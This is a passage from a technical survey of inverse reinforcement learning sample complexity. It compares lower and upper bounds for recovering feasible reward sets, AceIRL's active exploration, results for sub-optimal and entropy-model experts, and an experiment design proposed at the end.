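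This jump happens because the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, the same learner can keep a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, as long as it lowers the reward for the other action by 0.0009 (at γ = 0.9). The expert's action is then optimal even under the mistaken probabilities. Metelli and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on the action and the learner knows which actions the expert takes, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2H times the largest total error in any action's next-state probabilities. This is why their bounds don't contain the separability margin, which dominated Komanduru and Honorio's. Metelli and colleagues also show that the jumps return if the reward has to be the same at every stage, or if every other action has to be worse than the expert's by a fixed margin.

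### Why the whole set costs an extra factor of S

In the main theorem of Metelli and colleagues, the learner already knows the expert's policy and can query a simulator about any state, action and stage. All of its samples therefore go to learning the transitions. For δ ≤ 1/32 and problems above a small minimum size, there is always an IRL problem on which an algorithm needs, on average, at least

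(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

queries. If the transitions are the same at every stage, H³ becomes H² and 1/1024 becomes 1/512.

When δ is very small, the logarithm is the larger term in the last bracket, and the bound is of order H³SA · log(1/δ)/ε², the same form as for ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise S is the larger term, and the bound is of order H³S²A/ε². With 25 states, the two terms are equal at δ ≈ 0.00005, so the second rate applies at ordinary confidence levels.

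The proof uses a different kind of hard problem for each term. For the logarithmic term, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that reaches the good state slightly more often. The expert doesn't take that action, so the reward for that action must be low enough to cancel the advantage, and the learner has to find out which action it is. This takes on the order of AH² · log(1/δ)/ε² queries. Repeating the problem in every state and at every stage multiplies the number of queries by SH.

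For the other term, each action can lead to many states. The expert's action reaches all of them equally often, while every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. With 24 possible next states, there are 2.7 million ways to choose the favoured half. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states, S, so the information needed to identify the right one grows in proportion to S, and each query provides only a little of it.

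An ordinary reinforcement learner has only one reward, so it only needs to estimate values accurately for that reward. Suppose an action leads to 24 states with equal probability, and the learner tries it 2,400 times. If half of the states are worth 1 and half are worth −1, its estimate of the average value is typically off by about 0.016. But a learner that wants the whole feasible set of rewards needs an accurate estimate for every way of valuing the states, including the one that gives 1 to the states that came up more often than expected and −1 to the others. For that valuation, the error is typically about 0.078, and reducing it to 0.016 takes about 23 times as many trials.

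Metelli and colleagues note that exploration without a reward, as in the first phase of CATY-IRL, shows the same two regimes, since the learner has to prepare for whatever reward it receives later. The best known rate for such exploration is also H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε², though it counts episodes instead of queries. The extra factor of S therefore has little to do with inferring anything from an expert, because a reinforcement learner also needs those extra samples if it has to explore before it knows the reward.

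### Putting numbers into the formula

For 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, H³S²A is 8,000 × 625 × 4, or 2 × 10⁷, so the rate is 2 × 10⁷/ε² before constants. Its closeness to GAIL's 25 million steps at ε = 1 is a coincidence, since GAIL doesn't estimate a set of rewards.

Including the constants lowers the figure a great deal. At δ = 0.01, the full lower bound is about 5,700/ε², which is 570,000 queries for ε = 0.1, whereas the rate without constants gives two billion. Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple algorithm that queries every state, action and stage equally often. Its guarantee matches the lower bound except for constants and logarithms, but for this problem it comes to about 220 billion queries. The number of queries needed in the worst case is therefore between 570,000 and 220 billion, and many problems will be much easier than the worst one. Metelli and colleagues list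 several open questions, including how to replace the worst case with a count that fits the problem at hand.

Here ε is the error in the reward, and a reward that is off by ε can lead to a policy that loses on the order of Hε over H steps. To keep the policy's loss near 1 over 20 steps, the learner would need ε ≈ 0.05, which multiplies the number of samples by 400 compared with ε = 1. The lower bound applies only to the error in the reward, so it doesn't show that finding a good policy requires this many samples.

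### Exploring without a simulator

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner and colleagues) drops the assumption that the learner can query any state. The learner instead plays episodes from a fixed start and sees what the expert would do in each state it reaches. In one example, four paths lead to different objects, and the expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but recommend the carrot because the path to the treasure is very hard to walk. The learner can't tell whether this is the case until it has tried the paths.

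Their algorithm, AceIRL, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the transitions and the expert's policy from the data so far.
2. Calculate how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and stage.
3. Choose an exploration policy that should reduce this uncertainty most, counting only policies that could still be optimal.
4. Play a batch of episodes with it, and stop once the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

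AceIRL needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards between 0 and 1, where ε is now the policy's loss of value. Lindner and colleagues prove the same rate for uniform simulator queries, so a simulator doesn't improve their worst-case guarantee. A second bound for AceIRL can be lower when the best action is clearly better than the next best.

The experiments show a larger difference in the number of samples needed to bring a policy's regret below 0.4, on a scale where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The results below are averages over 50 runs. AceIRL updated its exploration policy every 50 episodes on the first two tasks and after every episode on the others.

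| Task | Uniform simulator queries | Random exploration | AceIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 48 |

On the first two tasks, AceIRL needed nearly six times as many samples because it had to walk to the informative states instead of querying them directly. On the grid, this restriction made almost no difference. A regret of 0.4 is a loose target, so these small sample counts don't contradict the large theoretical ones, but they show that some problems are much easier than the worst case.

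Lindner and colleagues call for a lower bound to find out whether IRL is inherently harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their rate has no extra factor of S because their criterion doesn't require accuracy for all rewards at once. Zhao and colleagues calculate that adding this requirement changes the rate to H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. They also criticise the criterion itself because it can put two IRL problems at distance zero even when the rewards those problems generate are far apart.

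### Zhao, Wang and Bai's answer

Zhao and colleagues compare rewards by the values they give to policies, averaged over the states that each policy visits, so an error in an unreachable state doesn't count. They start from the formula that generates every feasible reward from a choice of state values and penalties, and require the true and estimated formulas to agree for each choice.

Their offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, uses a fixed set of recorded episodes. The records may come from the expert or from some other policy, in which case they also have to show what the expert would have done. The algorithm estimates the transitions and the expert's actions by counting, puts the estimates into the formula, and subtracts a penalty for scarce data, much as Zeng and colleagues do. With high probability, the estimated reward is then never higher than the true one. The number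 of episodes needed is on the order of

H⁴S · C · log N/ε².

C measures how well the records cover the behaviour of interest, and log N reflects how many different rewards the learner has to get right. For 100 candidate rewards, log N is at most 4.6. For all possible rewards, it can be as large as S times a logarithm. Apart from log N, the rate is similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed records. Zhao and colleagues call IRL "no harder than standard RL" in this sense.

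If all the records come from the expert and the learner only has to value the expert's behaviour correctly, H⁴ falls to H³ and C is 1. The estimated reward is never too high and is accurate for the expert, so the best policy for that reward under the true transitions will still do almost as well as the expert.

The online algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration, first explores without a reward until it has a policy that covers the environment well. It then records episodes with that policy and runs the offline algorithm on them. This takes on the order of H⁴SA · log N/ε² episodes, and the guarantee covers the value of every policy. However, the theorem applies only when ε is at most 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). For 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁴, far smaller than any practical use would require.

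Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H³SA · min(S, A)/ε² for the online problem. It matches the upper bound, apart from a factor of H and logarithmic factors, when there are at least as many actions as states. Most problems have fewer actions than states, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether min(S, A) could be replaced by S.

The table compares these rates for the same 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. It omits constants and logarithms and assumes a moderate δ.

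| Target | Rate × ε² | Value | What it counts | What ε measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good policy for one observed reward | H³SA | 800,000 | Episodes | Lost value |
| Exploration for any later reward | H³S²A | 20 million | Episodes | Lost value |
| Whole feasible set, Metelli and colleagues | H³S²A | 20 million | Queries | Error in reward |
| Feasible set, AceIRL | H⁵SA | 320 million | Samples | Lost value |
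| All feasible rewards, Zhao and colleagues (lower bound) | H³SA · min(S, A) | 3.2 million | Episodes | Error in value |
| All feasible rewards, Zhao and colleagues (upper bound) | H⁴S²A | 400 million | Episodes | Error in value |

Covering all feasible rewards takes between 4 and 500 times as many episodes as ordinary reinforcement learning, according to the last two rows. The lower figure is more certain, because a better algorithm or proof could reduce the upper one.

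### Imperfect experts

All of these results assume an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds weaker experts to the optimal one, as when a racing team has both professionals and trainees. The learner knows a limit ξ on how much value each weaker expert loses compared with the optimal one.

Suppose that, in a state the agent visits only once, the best expert takes the first of two actions and a weaker expert takes the second. The best expert's choice shows that the first action's reward is at least as high as the second's, and the weaker expert's choice shows that the difference is at most ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first condition leaves half of the possible reward pairs. With ξ = 0.1, the two conditions together leave 9.5%.

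The smaller set isn't any cheaper to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as hard as with the optimal expert alone, for which the rate in a discounted problem is

SA(S + log(1/δ))/((1 − γ)²ε²).

A second lower bound grows as the weaker experts' actions become rarer, because the learner has to see a rare action before it can use it. Ignoring constants, for 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this bound is larger than the first only if the probability of such an action is below about 1 in 2,600. The main added requirement is usually the extra demonstrations, since each query in this set-up returns an action from every expert.

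*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on its loss, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. The paper shows when the optimal policy, which the learner never sees, would be nearly optimal under the remaining rewards. This can happen even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that together they cover enough of the task. The paper doesn't give a new sampling rate.

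This was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and recorded 100 trajectories. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The result depends on the declared limits being correct. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, and more recordings won't recover it.

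### Experts who follow the entropy model

Another way to avoid estimating the whole set is to choose one reward by a fixed rule. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known temperature (the inverse of η). Potential shaping still leaves many rewards that fit, and from these they choose the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the expert visits.

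The learner first clones the expert's policy and then calculates this reward from the logarithms of the cloned policy's action probabilities. If the learner knows the transitions, the second step doesn't magnify the error from the first. On this measure, recovering the reward needs essentially no more data than behavioural cloning.

If a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 100 times as many steps, as in the simple case of estimating a probability. If the learner knows only that the expert's Q values vary smoothly with the state, the squared error falls as

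N^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where d is the number of state variables and β is the degree of smoothness. Belomestny and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, apart from logarithms. With β = 1 and 17 state variables, as many as in a HalfCheetah observation, a tenfold reduction would take 10¹⁹ times as many steps. With β = 17 it would take 1,000 times as many. How fast the learner can recover the reward thus depends heavily on how simple the expert's behaviour is.

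These rates also require that every action have some minimum probability and that the starting point's influence on the expert's path fade fairly quickly. If the learner doesn't know the transitions, it has to approximate them from the same recordings, which adds error. Because the error is averaged over what the expert does, the recovered reward may be inaccurate in states the expert rarely visits.

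For some purposes, the learner doesn't need to choose a reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as a substitute reward, the same shortcut described earlier for text. This gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment.

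For example, suppose the expert in the original two-state problem goes right 90% of the time in both states, with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The substitute reward is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 for going right and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303 for going left. Always going right is worth −1.05 in total and always going left −23.03, a difference of about 22. If the true reward depends only on the state, state 2 must be worth 2.44 more than state 1 to produce this behaviour. Starting from state 1, always going right makes 9 discounted visits to state 2, so it also earns about 22 more than always going left.

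Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the error in such comparisons shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, even with flexible estimates of the policy and the transitions, if those estimates are accurate enough. The result again requires the expert to take every action with some minimum probability, so it doesn't cover an expert who always takes the same action in the same state.

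### When IRL costs more

Whether IRL is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the learner has to recover. In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues distinguish estimating the whole reward set from the older goal of picking a single reward that best separates the expert from other policies. If the learner needs only one reward, or a short list of candidates, for the environment where the expert acted, the known rates are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The problem can be easier still if the expert follows the entropy model, because the learner may not need to practise at all. IRL needs more samples when the learner has to get every feasible reward right, by a factor of at most about S, apart from powers of H.

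That factor can't explain the benchmark counts. It comes from actions that can lead to many states, and in the 24-state example above it was one less than the number of possible next states. On a grid where each action can lead to at most five cells, the same calculation gives a factor of about 4, however large the grid is. The factor doesn't arise in MuJoCo, where transitions are deterministic, and S is infinite there because the states are continuous. The formulas also leave out how a neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar ones.

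Small problems with random transitions would be better for measuring how many extra samples it takes to recover a reward. An experimenter could fix A, H and the acceptable loss of value, increase the number of states from 25 to 100, and let each action lead to any state. The same problems would be given to a learner that sees the reward, a second that infers a single reward from the expert, and a third that estimates the whole feasible set. If the worst-case rates describe these problems, the first learner's sample count should rise about 4-fold and the third's about 16-fold. If the second learner's count also rises about 4-fold, inferring a single reward adds at most a constant factor, which is the ratio of the second learner's count to the first's. Repeating the test with only five possible next states per action would show whether the third learner's disadvantage stops growing, as the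 calculation above predicts.
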